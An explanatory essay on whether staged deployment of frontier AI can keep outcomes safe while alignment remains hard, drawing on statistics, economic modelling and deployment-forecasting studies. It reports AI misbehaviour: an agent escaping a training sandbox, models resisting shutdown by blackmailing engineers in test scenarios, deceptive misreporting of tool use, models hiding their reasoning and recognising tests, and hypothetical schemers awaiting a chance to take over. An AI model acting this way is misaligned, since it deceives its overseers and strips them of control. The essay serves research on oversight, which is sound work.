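# Whether staged deployment of frontier AI could lead to safe outcomes if alignment stays hard

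## What staged deployment is and what the hope assumes

Staged deployment means putting a new AI model into use step by step. The developer gives the model to a few people, or lets it do a few things, watches what happens, and then decides whether to expand its use, wait or withdraw it. It matters most for frontier models, which are among the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google build them, and some expect to build superintelligence, AI far better than the best humans at virtually all intellectual tasks.

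Nobody yet knows how to make a superintelligent system reliably do what its makers intend. Some people hope the outcome will be safe even if this problem remains unsolved, because they expect companies that believe they are close to superintelligence to become careful and release it slowly, under tight control.

### Why alignment is hard

Alignment means making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers and users intend; misalignment is the failure to do so. Alignment is hard partly because of how developers make models. A model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights. Training sets them through an enormous number of small adjustments toward outputs that score better, and no engineer chooses them one by one. In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), compared studying the result to neuroscience, in that researchers can identify small mechanisms, but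 no description they can fully understand captures how the whole model works. He called large training runs experiments and said that their results sometimes surprise the company.

Pachocki distinguishes goal alignment (whether a system tries to do the task it is given) from value alignment (whether it holds to general principles when its instructions conflict or the situation is unfamiliar). His long-term worry is whether value alignment will generalize, because training covers a limited range of situations and more capable models end up working in situations further and further from that range.

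Developers train for alignment in two main ways. They can reward behavior that fits a written specification, usually with another AI as the judge. This works well on average but depends heavily on which cases the training covered. In an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, OpenAI's agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) followed a rule against manipulating people but took other actions that were out of scope and against the spirit of what they had learned elsewhere. Developers can also shape the text from which a model first learns, so that it starts out imitating well-behaved characters. Pachocki explained that enough later training on very hard goals can undo this, because the model learns to twist good-sounding reasoning to support whatever reaches the goal.

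A developer that cannot guarantee a model will behave well can still try to monitor it. OpenAI's main tool for this is the chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. The company tries not to reward or punish this reasoning, so that training gives the model no direct incentive to hide anything. Pachocki reported that OpenAI can rely on this tool less and less. Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AIs, which the company has to supervise. They have also become better at manipulating their own reasoning, and they can do more without writing it out.

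Alignment can stay hard even while it improves. Pachocki described GPT-6 Astra as significantly better aligned than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, but nobody can show that alignment is improving fast enough to keep ahead of capability, and he thought it might not be.

### One model, from training to published weights

While a company trains a new frontier model, only its own staff and computers should be exposed to it. The staff learn roughly how capable the model is, and they can stop the run and delete the weights if they dislike what they see. But models in training now run code and use tools, so containment can fail even at this stage. OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026 after an agent escaped a training sandbox, the closed computing environment meant to hold it, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people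 AI can get*.

During testing, evaluators check the model for dangerous abilities and bad conduct. Few people are exposed to it at this stage, and the company can still easily cancel the release. How much the company learns depends on whether the model acts the same way in tests as it does when its actions have real consequences. According to Pachocki, future systems will have to hold to human values whether or not they believe people are supervising them. A model that behaved well only under supervision would pass an ordinary test.

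The next stage is internal deployment, in which the developer uses its own model inside the company, often before any release or without one. Staff find out how the model handles long stretches of real work with access to the company's code and machines. They can switch it off, but they cannot easily undo its contributions to other projects, including the next model. Recursive self-improvement, in which AI models are used to build more capable models that then do the same, would also happen at this stage. A company could therefore run a large part of the risk without releasing anything to the public.

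In a restricted release, the company gives the model only to selected outside users. These might be people who defend important computer networks, since Pachocki saw a narrow window for using the best models to secure critical systems. The company learns of uses its own staff never thought of. It can cut off an account at any time, but a user who has already found a security hole with the model's help will still know about it.

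General release opens the model to any customer and exposes everyone to its risks, including people who never chose to use it. Rare failures appear because so many users create situations that testers did not imagine. The company can withdraw the model afterward, but rivals keep what they learned from it. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, said in a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that a breakthrough product would not show competitors how to build it, but would show them that something different was possible, and they would start working out how. Competitors can also train models on a released model's outputs, a technique called distillation.

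Publishing the weights is the most open form of general release. Anyone can then copy the model, study its internals, remove its safeguards and run it on private machines. Outside researchers gain a kind of access that no earlier stage offers, but the developer can no longer recall the model. Across the stages of deployment, those that reveal the most about real use tend to be the hardest to reverse.

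### Three kinds of staging, and pacing

The path just described mostly gives more people access to the model. A developer can also stage by permissions, keeping the same users but gradually allowing the model to do more. For example, the model might at first only answer questions, then run code that a person approves, then act unattended. Or the developer can stage by capability, releasing weaker models before stronger ones or holding capability below some threshold until safeguards are ready.

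Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, proposed capability staging for the whole industry on November 30, 2026. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow, and a developer would have to show adequate safeguards before crossing each threshold. As a shared yardstick OpenAI backs perplexity, which Constantin describes as a score of how well a model predicts text. For a text of *N* words or word-pieces it is

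exp( −(1/*N*) · Σ log *p*ᵢ ),

where *p*ᵢ is the probability that the model gave to the piece that actually came next. A perplexity of 8 means that the model is, on average, as unsure as if it were choosing among eight equally likely continuations, so lower is better.

A single score makes agreement easier, but it may be a poor measure of danger. Pachocki himself pointed out that an AI could become very dangerous by surpassing enough human abilities, even if it didn't match all of them. The proposal also doesn't specify where to set the first limit, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

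Pacing means deliberately slowing the growth of AI capabilities, without stopping development, so that safety work can keep up. It differs from staging, which controls who can use a model that already exists. A company could keep a model from the public for a year while using it to build a successor, which would be staging without pacing. It could also train slowly and then release the result to everyone on one day. Some measures are both staging and pacing. For example, a waiting period bars a developer from using a new model to build more capable ones for a fixed time after training, which slows capability growth by restricting internal deployment. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has argued for pacing in an essay that, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI #197*, proposes legislation and describes steps the company took on its own.

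### From GPT-2 to the straight shot

In 2019 OpenAI released its text generator GPT-2 in successively larger versions over nine months, citing the risk of misuse. In February 2023 Altman made a general case in OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* that gradual release was the safest way to AGI, the company's term for AI systems generally smarter than humans. He argued that most expert predictions about AI had been wrong, so planning without experience of deployed systems would not work. Developers should deploy weaker systems, learn from them and correct course, and so avoid situations with only "one shot to get it right". Gradual release would also give people and governments time to adapt and to regulate while the stakes were still fairly low.

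*Planning for AGI and beyond* says that many at the company also thought AGI would be safest if it arrived early and then improved slowly. They expected coordination to be easier in that case, and developers to have less spare computing power for turning a new method into a sudden jump in capability.

OpenAI said that it was becoming more cautious as its systems approached AGI, and that it would significantly change its plans for continuous deployment if the harms came to outweigh the benefits. It favored independent audits before releases and expected that developers would need to slow down together at critical moments. But Altman also expected that once AI could speed up its own progress, the final stages would go quickly even if the transition began slowly. This is a problem for the theory behind staged deployment, because most of the danger would then come in the fast final stages, after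 most of the learning had happened.

Astral Codex Ten's *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"* also doubted the promises, comparing OpenAI to an oil firm that carries on as usual while planning to do an amazing job on climate change at some indefinite date. It suggested that even an honest firm in that position might keep waiting for a final proof of crisis that never arrives.

Sutskever took a different route at first. On June 19, 2024, he announced a new company, Safe Superintelligence, with Daniel Gross and his OpenAI colleague Daniel Levy (Fortune, 2024). In its founding statement, Safe Superintelligence called itself the first "straight-shot" laboratory, with "one goal and one product". It planned to sell no weaker systems along the way, to avoid product cycles and short-term commercial pressure. It still planned to advance capabilities as fast as possible, provided safety stayed ahead.

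By November 2025 Sutskever was less sure. When Patel asked whether the straight shot was still the plan, he answered "maybe". He still saw merit in staying out of the market, where competition forces difficult trade-offs, but he also saw value in letting the world see powerful AI, because watching such a system work is very different from reading an essay about it. He said that over the past year he had come to place "more importance on AI being deployed incrementally and in advance", and that this might affect his company's plans. This was only a partial reversal, since he told Patel that even a straight shot would have ended in a gradual release, and that the open question was what the first released system should be.

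### The hope and its four conditions

Sutskever also told Patel that AI will at some point start to feel powerful, and that all AI companies will then become "much more paranoid" about safety. He said people who work on AI do not yet feel that it is powerful because they see its mistakes. Once that changes, he expected fierce competitors to collaborate and governments and the public to want something done.

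In its clearest form, the hope is that weaker systems, once released, would show people what AI can do. This would alarm developers, who would then release stronger systems only in small, controlled steps. Each step would reveal failures while they are still small enough to fix.

The strong form of the hope is that controlled deployment would be enough even if alignment stays hard. Sutskever did not go quite that far. He expected worried companies to converge on making the first real superintelligence aligned, so in his account caution leads to alignment rather than replacing it. He also thought capping the power of the strongest systems would help, though he was not sure how to do it.

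For staged deployment to lead to safety, four conditions must all hold: developers believe the danger is real, that belief changes what they do, the change survives competition, and controlled deployment is enough for safety. Suppose someone gives each condition an 80 percent chance if the earlier ones hold. The chance of all four is then 0.8⁴, or about 41 percent. These figures are only illustrative, and the world could turn out safe for some other reason, but someone can be fairly confident in each condition and still expect at least one to fail.

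Evidence about what AI developers believe comes mainly from what their leaders and staff say, especially when saying it could harm their interests. Pachocki, the chief scientist of a leading developer, wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to "continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". His statement suggests that at least someone in charge takes the danger seriously, but it isn't evidence of how widely others in the industry share that belief.

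The evidence for a change in conduct is different. It would show companies holding back models, delaying training runs, and keeping to their safety frameworks even when doing so hurts them. A safety framework is a company's published policy on which capabilities require which safeguards before it trains or deploys further. Outsiders can rarely check this conduct themselves, so verification depends heavily on embedded evaluators, who are outside assessors with access to a company similar to an employee's. OpenAI's September pause was a change in conduct, but it came after an agent had escaped, so it is better evidence that developers react to incidents than that they act before them.

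Developers also face pressure from rivals. Constantin quotes OpenAI as saying that its pause came "at a real competitive cost". Pachocki did not think that greatly accelerating AI research was the right collective choice, yet OpenAI was directing its work toward recursive self-improvement because he saw no other way to stay at the frontier. Even a company designed to avoid the market may feel commercial pressure. Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) reported estimates that some investors in Safe Superintelligence, which had raised $7 billion, were pressing Sutskever to show progress toward a product.

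Whether rivals will hold back depends largely on what kind of contest they are in. In an assurance game, each side prefers to go slowly if the other does and to rush if the other rushes, so credible promises and good verification could keep everyone from rushing. If each side does better by rushing whatever the others do, promises will not be enough. Useful evidence includes how far ahead the leaders are, how much they would lose by delaying, and whether rivals have ever matched one another's restraint.

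Good intentions do least to secure the sufficiency condition, which is that staged deployment is enough to produce safe outcomes. Patel made the best short case for it in his conversation with Sutskever, arguing that aircraft and the Linux operating system became safer mostly because people used them, noticed failures and corrected them. The comparison works where failures are visible and survivable, and where the next version resembles the last. Unlike a faulty aircraft part, a misaligned model might perform better under inspection. If capability jumped far enough between two stages, the lessons from the earlier system would also no longer apply. Useful evidence would show whether behavior at a weak or closely watched stage predicts behavior at a stronger and freer one, and whether developers can detect a difference before they take a step they cannot reverse.

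## Arguments about what gradual exposure can reveal

Even if every developer believed in the danger, acted on that belief and faced no pressure from rivals, staged deployment would still have to reveal dangerous failures before they became disastrous. Whether it can depends on how AI systems fail and on how much anyone can learn from a system that has not failed yet.

### The case for small steps

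With most technologies, a defect causes many small accidents for every large one, so engineers usually discover it through a small one. An AI agent that misjudges which files it may delete will probably destroy somebody's holiday photos before it destroys a hospital's records, because far more people ask for help with photos. If the developer then fixes the defect, the fix also prevents the hospital accident, even if nobody had foreseen that accident.

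Small steps also limit the harm from whatever the developer has overlooked, and they give people outside the company time to adapt. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) reports that the company's model Mythos Preview found more than ten thousand serious security holes in important software within a few weeks. Repairing the holes then became the slow part of defending that software. If defenders get such a model some months before attackers, they can spend those months on repairs.

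These arguments assume that large failures have the same causes as small ones. That is reasonable for a careless agent, but much less reasonable for one that wants more power than its makers gave it, since a small, visible attempt to seize power would only get it switched off.

### An economic model of slow adoption

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) uses an economic model to work out how fast a society should adopt a powerful technology that might turn out to be harmful. In the model, each of many sectors can keep an old, safe technology or switch to a new one whose productivity grows faster. If the new technology leads to a disaster, every sector using it suffers damage in proportion to how capable the technology has become, and some of those sectors cannot switch back.

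Nobody knows at the start whether a disaster is coming. If one is, it has the same chance λ of arriving each year, so every quiet year is mild evidence that none will come. The probability μ that a disaster lies ahead therefore falls over time:

dμ/d*t* = −λμ(1 − μ).

A planner who cares about the whole society should switch a sector to the new technology only when

α*N* − *O* > μλη · [ *O*/(ρ − *g*) + (δ − α)*N*/(ρ − *G*) ].

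Here *N* and *O* are the productivity of the new and old technologies, and *G* and *g* are their growth rates. For each sector, α is how well the new technology suits it, δ is how much damage a disaster would do there, and η is the chance that it could not switch back. Society discounts the future at rate ρ. The left side is what the sector gains today by switching. The right side is the yearly chance of a disaster that traps the sector, multiplied by what society would then lose, which is the output of the old technology plus the net harm of being stuck with the new one.

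The main result is that adoption should start slowly and speed up later. Sectors where a disaster would do the least damage should adopt first, and others should follow as disaster comes to seem less likely and the gains grow. When the possible damage is large, adoption should eventually be slower if the technology grows faster, because a more capable technology does more harm if it goes wrong, and a short delay sacrifices little of the benefit when most of it lies far in the future.

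In one example, Acemoglu and Lensman set the initial probability of disaster at 20 percent and assume that a disaster, if one is coming, takes 20 years on average to arrive. Half of the sectors using the new technology cannot switch back to the old one, and the damage ranges from one to five times a sector's output. Full adoption should take about 40 years if the old technology grows by 2 percent a year and the new one by 2.6 percent, but almost 60 years if the new one grows by 3.8 percent.

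With those numbers, the equation for μ implies that one quiet year lowers the probability of disaster from 20 percent to about 19.2 percent, and ten quiet years lower it to about 13 percent. A company that widens access every few weeks would learn almost nothing from the quiet weeks between steps.

Private firms in this economy adopt too fast because they bear only part of the damage. A firm makes the same calculation as the planner but uses a smaller number than δ, so it switches earlier. In the example, firms count only the square root of the damage, so a firm whose sector would suffer four times its output acts as if the figure were two. A developer could therefore estimate the risk honestly and still go too fast, because most of the harm would fall on other people. Firms may also adopt in the wrong order. Acemoglu and Lensman point out that AI-made disinformation could be disastrous for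 democracy and still be profitable for social media platforms. They suggest taxing the use of the technology, or keeping it out of the most dangerous sectors until the risk of disaster is low enough.

The model gives only limited support to staged deployment. It assumes that society learns as time passes, however many sectors use the technology, so the result favors waiting but doesn't show whether society learns from deployment itself. Acemoglu and Lensman acknowledge that early use might speed up learning or increase the risk, and leave both possibilities to later work. In their example, society can also return half of the affected sectors to the old technology after a disaster, whereas a misaligned superintelligence might leave nothing to return to. If no sector could switch back, the right side of the inequality would double, and the planner would wait even longer.

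### What a million clean uses can prove

Deployment can teach things that waiting cannot, but statistics limits how much. Suppose each use of a model has the same probability *p* of a serious failure, and each use is independent of the others. The chance of *n* uses without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which is very close to e^(−*pn*) when *p* is small. To find the highest failure rate that a clean record leaves open at 95 percent confidence, set this chance to 5 percent:

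e^(−*pn*) = 0.05, so *p* = −ln(0.05)/*n* ≈ 3/*n*.

Drug regulators rely on this "rule of three" for side effects that never appeared in a trial, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*. *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help* (2021) applies the same formula to how far a self-driving car must drive without a fatal accident before it can be called safe.

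After a million uses without a serious failure, the failure rate could still be as high as 3 in a million. At a billion uses a day, that rate would mean 3,000 serious failures a day. The true rate may be much lower, or even zero, but a million uses are too few to establish that. To bring the upper limit down to one failure a day, the developer would need 3 billion uses without a serious failure.

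The same arithmetic limits how fast a release can safely widen. If the next stage is ten times as large as all the use so far, a record with no failures is still compatible with about 30 failures in that stage. To keep that number below one, the next stage would have to be less than a third of the size of all earlier use combined. Thirty failures may be acceptable if they reveal an ordinary bug, but even one is too many if nobody can undo it.

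These figures are also optimistic, because they assume that the next uses will resemble the earlier ones. *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases* (2022) gives the example of software that recognizes stop signs. If engineers test it on images from public streets in Germany, the failure rate they measure applies only to public streets in Germany. Likewise, if only 1,000 of a model's million uses gave it control of a company's network, the limit for that kind of work is 3 in 1,000, and the other 999,000 uses provide little evidence about it.

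Testers can partly correct for this. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) proposes weighting test results by how often each condition will occur in real use. But weighting cannot make up for conditions that never occurred in testing, such as an AI being in charge of training its own successor. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) similarly warns against relying on safety cases, structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use, because they cannot rule out unknown risks and so may create a false sense of safety.

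Clean records may also contain failures that nobody noticed. For example, an AI agent can leave a security hole in a program, and the hole may go undiscovered for years. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, recommends checking how thoroughly a study looked for side effects before drawing conclusions from the fact that it found none. If a developer's monitoring catches only one serious failure in ten, the upper limit on the failure rate rises from 3 to 30 in a million uses, or up to 30,000 failures a day at a billion daily uses.

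Failures may also happen together, because copies of a model share the same weights and whatever sets off one copy may set off all of them. Suppose the million uses took place over 100 days, and the danger is a news event that would make every copy misbehave on the same day. The record then contains only 100 trials for that danger, and the limit is about 3 percent a day.

More data from wider testing, better monitoring and a longer record could in principle fix all of these weaknesses, but it would not help with a system that behaves well only while it is weak. Suppose someone thinks there is a 10 percent chance that a model is waiting for a better opportunity to pursue its own goals. If a waiting model and an aligned one would both pass every test, that estimate should still be 10 percent after a billion uses without misbehavior. Only a test on which the two would behave differently can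 change the estimate, and researchers have begun to measure how well existing tests distinguish them.

### The first dangerous system

The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky made a more general argument of this kind in his 2022 essay *AGI Ruin*. In his view, a misaligned system could kill everyone once it is capable enough. Developers can watch weaker systems fail and fix them, but a bad enough mistake with a system this capable would leave nobody alive to fix it. The first such system must therefore already be safe when it starts operating, and developers have to learn how to make it safe by working on systems too weak to be dangerous.

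Yudkowsky doubted that such work would carry over to more capable systems. They have options that weaker ones lack, so some problems may appear only at high capability, and others may return after a fix that seemed to work. One problem he expected was that AIs would deliberately appear more aligned than they were. If this problem appeared after about half of the others, the rest would first appear in systems already able to hide them. He also thought that stopping below the dangerous level would not help for long, because less careful developers would reach it within a few years. He believed people would eventually solve alignment if they could retry as often as they liked. He and Nate Soares presented the argument to a general audience in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

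Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, replied to Yudkowsky in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022). He agreed that developers have to get the first critical try right, but disagreed that they can learn nothing about alignment from earlier failures. He thought Yudkowsky often blurred these two claims. Yudkowsky did allow that weaker systems can provide plenty of information, so they disagree mainly about how much of it will still apply on the first critical try.

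Christiano expected much of what developers learn from weaker systems to apply to stronger ones. Developers train models continuously as capability rises, so he saw no need for alignment to survive one drastic leap. He also doubted that systems would hide their abilities until they were ready to strike, because training rewards impressive performance and weeds out systems that hold back. He therefore expected people to see a slightly less impressive system before any that could overpower humanity. He argued that researchers could study deceptive AI before it became deadly.

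The point about training is convincing for abilities but much less so for intentions. A system could show everything it can do and still give no sign of what it would do with more power. Christiano himself accepted that, at some level of capability, systems with a wide range of motives would perform well in training, because performing well lets a system keep its influence. Behavior could also change abruptly even if capability improves gradually. A system only slightly more capable than the one before it may be the first that could succeed in taking over, and so the first with a reason to try. Christiano thought there was a good chance that an AI catastrophe would look like an abrupt coup, with little opportunity for resistance.

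He also thought nothing would force companies to solve alignment in time, though the hope depends on such pressure. Humanity usually solves technical problems by having its failures "thrown in our face", he said, but companies can probably build valuable AI products without solving alignment. He concluded that this makes the problem vastly harder for institutions, though not so much harder for science. If he is right, staged deployment gives developers a chance to learn about alignment, but they would have to look for failures that customers don't complain about.

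How much researchers can learn also depends on which models they study. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued that slowing down in 2023 to work on aligning that year's models would have been like studying human psychology through "experiments on bacteria". Those models could not deceive people in any significant way or act coherently in the world. He called current models "an almost endless gold mine" of insight, and believed that an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

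If the most informative models are the last ones before AI becomes dangerous, the late stages of deployment need to be long. Even a year or two may not be enough. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, argued that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, even if AI speeds up safety research.

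### Risk before release

Staged release controls what the public can do with a model, but a model can be dangerous before the public gets it. METR, which evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, argued this in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025). Testing just before release makes sense for cars and toys, which mainly endanger their buyers, but a powerful AI model can endanger everyone while it is still inside the company. Thieves might steal its weights, or employees might secretly misuse it. The model itself might sabotage research or copy itself to computers outside the company's control.

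METR also pointed out that training a model is harder to undo than using it. A company that stops using a model ends the risks of using it, but somebody could still steal the weights as long as they exist. Protecting against theft requires good security, because releasing the model to fewer people doesn't prevent it.

*AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a report from the AI safety organization Apollo Research, examines how a company's internal use of AI could lead to a loss of control. Its main concern is scheming, in which an AI system covertly pursues misaligned goals. A company might unknowingly use a scheming system for its AI research, or even in place of its safety researchers. The system could then gather computing power and access through its ordinary work, and influence later models, before anyone outside the company had used it.

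Companies have strong reasons to use their best models this way. AI researchers are their scarcest and most valuable workers, so a company that can automate their work gets further ahead of its rivals. Stix and colleagues expected that companies might release less and less to the public to protect such a lead, and might keep some of their most capable systems internal for as long as they use them. The later stages of deployment, and the learning expected from them, would then never happen.

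Internal deployment also has fewer observers. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) notes that companies often respond with improvements when problems with a public model become visible, but that outsiders have nothing to respond to when a model is used only internally. Some of the people best placed to notice a problem may also be relying on the model for their own work.

Still, this is a stronger objection to staged release than to staged deployment, because a company can also deploy a model internally in stages. METR recommended testing for dangerous abilities before widespread internal use. Stix and colleagues proposed testing for scheming before any internal use, giving employees access according to need, and setting up an oversight board. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, outside evaluators examined agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and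 OpenAI. They concluded that these agents could plausibly start small operations without human knowledge or permission, but could not make them very hard to stop.

### When the stages get shorter

Recursive self-improvement makes it harder to learn from gradual exposure because it leaves less time for each stage. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that the length of tasks AI models can reliably complete on their own was doubling roughly every four months, compared with every seven months before. At the newer pace, that length would grow almost fivefold (2^(9/4) ≈ 4.8) during a staged release as long as GPT-2's, which took nine months. By the end, the developer would have learned a lot about a model far weaker than its latest one. If models took over the work of building their successors, the gap between the two models would widen further.

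A company can make up for some of the lost time by running more tests at once. That works for failures that show up within a single task, but some harms take months or years to appear, however many copies of a model are running. Anthropic wrote that more intelligence cannot reveal "what a drug does over decades of use". In Acemoglu and Lensman's model economy, people learn about disaster only in this slow way. A technology that improves faster gives them no more evidence per year and does more damage if it goes wrong.

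Anthropic considered it possible that the rare misalignment in today's models would compound as those models build their successors, becoming more frequent and less understood until people lose control. If the rate of serious misbehavior doubled with each generation, it would be about a thousand times higher after ten generations. Models might instead be aligned and capable enough to solve the problem, or wise enough to stop. Anthropic was not sure that anyone could build the tools to tell which was happening.

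Christiano expected a more gradual process, in which AI improves itself by doing research much as humans do. He thought that by the time AI can double the pace of AI research, it should also be able to greatly speed up alignment research. He granted that AIs might still fail to solve alignment, just as humans have. The speedup also helps only if companies use their models for alignment research as readily as for capabilities research.

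Work that AI has not yet sped up also slows the process. Under Amdahl's law, a principle from computing, the slowest part of a process limits the speed of the whole. Human review of code became such a bottleneck at Anthropic once Claude was writing most of it. But human review is also a safeguard, and a company in a hurry has a strong incentive to hand it to AI. Anthropic has already added an automated reviewer that reads each proposed change. The company checked the reviewer against past incidents on its website and found that it would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind them.

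## Experiments on whether early tests predict later behaviour

Staged deployment relies on the model behaving at each new step roughly as it did at the one before. But with each step, more people use the model and ask it for different things, and it may gain tools or start working with copies of itself. Researchers have studied several of these changes by comparing what a developer could have known beforehand with what happened afterward.

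### From a thousand queries to a hundred thousand

The simplest change is that the model gets more use. If *n* uses produce no failures, the failure rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, but that calculation gives every clean answer equal weight. A model that refuses a forbidden request once might still grant it one time in a thousand. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) learned more from the same number of queries by measuring how close each one came to causing a failure.

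They start with a sample of perhaps 1,000 queries of the kind the model will receive after release. For each query they estimate *p*, the probability that the model's answer will show the bad behavior. They can do this by collecting many answers to the same query, or by calculating it from the probabilities the model gives to particular words. They then turn *p* into a score that rises with it:

ψ = −log(−log *p*).

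They keep only the ten highest scores, since most of the risk usually comes from the few worst queries. If *S* is the fraction of queries that score above ψ, then at the top end the points should lie close to a straight line,

log *S* = *a*ψ + *b*.

Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample, gives the reason to expect a line. The forecast for the worst of *n* queries comes from setting *S* to 1/*n*, reading ψ off the line and converting it back into a probability.

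Suppose the worst query in 100 produces the bad behaviour with probability 10⁻⁶, and the worst in 1,000 with probability 10⁻³. If the trend continues, with every tenfold increase in queries halving the exponent, the worst query in 10,000 should produce it with probability 10^(−1.5), or about 3 percent, and the worst in 100,000 with probability 10^(−0.75), or about 18 percent. A developer who tried each of the first 1,000 queries once would almost certainly have seen nothing wrong.

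Jones and colleagues tested the method on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3 Haiku, using versions of each from before and after safety training. The queries were automated attempts to get information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. From samples of 100 to 1,000 queries, they forecast how likely the worst query among 10,000 to 90,000 was to succeed. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true probability 72 percent of the time. It was too low in 34 percent of cases, compared with 72 percent for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. Underestimates matter most because they would encourage a developer to go ahead.

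The researchers also gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown and copying itself elsewhere, with up to 100,000 sets of standing instructions. When the small sample had shown no misaligned choice, the forecast of the highest probability of such a choice was off by 14 percentage points on average, compared with 18 for the simpler method. The improvement is modest, and a model's answers to such questions may not match what it would do in a real task.

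The method's forecasts have been accurate for deployments at most a thousand times larger than the test, whereas popular models handle billions of queries a day. Like the 3/*n* calculation, the method also assumes that later queries are of the same kind as earlier ones. If a model misbehaves only in a situation that the sample doesn't contain, neither the ten highest scores nor the forecast will show anything unusual.

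### Forecasts checked after release

Developers can make test queries realistic by reusing real ones. According to the online reference site Longterm Wiki, OpenAI reported results in December 2025 from tests built on user traffic. A later OpenAI paper, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, compared such tests with what happened after release. The researchers took people's conversations with an existing model, removed its last reply and had the unreleased model write a new one. An AI grader checked the new replies for 20 kinds of misbehavior, such as producing sexual content or deceiving the user about the use of a tool. After the release, the same grader checked real conversations with the new model.

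The study covered about 1.3 million conversations from four releases in the GPT-5 series, between August 2025 and March 2026. For GPT-5.4, the researchers finalized their forecasts before looking at the outcomes, although they had updated the method after the model's release.

The simulation correctly predicted whether a problem would become more or less common in 12 of 13 cases, counting only kinds of disallowed content whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. OpenAI's usual test, a collection of prompts that had caused trouble before, was right in 7 of 13, about the same as guessing.

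Predicting the actual rates was harder. For GPT-5.4, assuming that every rate would stay the same as for the previous model worked about as well overall as the simulation, partly because many rates hardly changed. Where rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation came closer in 8 of 11 categories. Developers most need a warning in those cases, but 11 categories from one release is a small sample.

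The least accurate forecast was for what OpenAI calls calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had done a search. Williams and colleagues forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times higher. Most of the error came from differences between the test environment and the real product. If the two had matched exactly, the largest error in any category would have been about 2.5-fold. Engineers can remove many such differences, but a developer deliberately changes the environment when it gives a model new tools at the next stage.

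The researchers found in retrospect that their simulation would have revealed calculator hacking before the release of GPT-5.1, the model with which it first appeared. This is encouraging, though the evidence covers only one, fairly common fault.

Agents are harder to simulate because their actions depend on files, websites and other programs. Letting an unreleased agent act on the real ones could cause the harm the test is meant to prevent. Williams and colleagues therefore had another model imitate the responses of the agent's tools, using copies of the code and records of earlier sessions. They tried this on work that OpenAI staff had given to coding agents. When GPT-5.4 had to pick the real session from a pair, it chose the simulated one 49.5 percent of the time, close to the 50 percent expected from guessing. Without the copies and records, the figure was 11.6 percent. A developer could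 use such a simulation before internal deployment.

Outsiders can use a less accurate version of the method. The average forecast was off by a factor of 2.4 using public conversations from 2023 and 2024, compared with 1.75 using OpenAI's private ones. That may be accurate enough to detect when a company's published figures are badly wrong.

Very rare failures are still unlikely to appear in a simulation. A failure that happens once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10 percent chance (1 − e^(−0.1)) of appearing in a simulation of one million.

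### When models recognize a test

Models sometimes recognize that they are being tested and behave differently as a result. OpenAI has acknowledged that this has already affected the results of alignment tests. Williams and colleagues measured how easily GPT-5.2 could recognize a test by showing it complete records of its own earlier work and asking whether each came from a test or from ordinary use. For every conventional test, it classified at least 98.9 percent of the records as tests. It classified only 5.4 percent of real conversations and 5.1 percent of simulated ones as tests.

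Recognizing a test when asked is different from thinking about it unprompted. In tests for scheming, GPT-5.2's written reasoning showed awareness of a test in 27 percent of runs, compared with about 0.02 percent of real conversations. The true share may be higher, since a model could notice a test without writing that down. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. This is one reason Lindsey's team at Anthropic, which studies what happens inside models, now wants to monitor their internal activity directly.

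Tests built from real conversations contain few clues that the model is being tested, but they also give it few opportunities to gain by misbehaving. People who ask a chatbot for a recipe or help with an essay are not offering it control of anything important, so these tests cannot distinguish an aligned model from one that is waiting for a better opportunity.

### Alignment training in new situations

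A developer that finds a fault at one stage can train the model to behave better and then move to the next stage. This helps only if the better behaviour carries over.

Good behavior in chat failed to carry over to agent tasks in Anthropic's Claude 4 models. Nearly all of their training in harmless behavior consisted of chats without tools. That had been enough for earlier models, which people mostly used for chatting. But when researchers put the new models into fictional scenarios as agents, the models sometimes blackmailed engineers to avoid being shut down. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, concluded that this gap in training was largely responsible. A company that staged deployment by permissions, allowing chat first and tools later, could have seen good behavior throughout the first stage and wrongly expected it to continue in the second.

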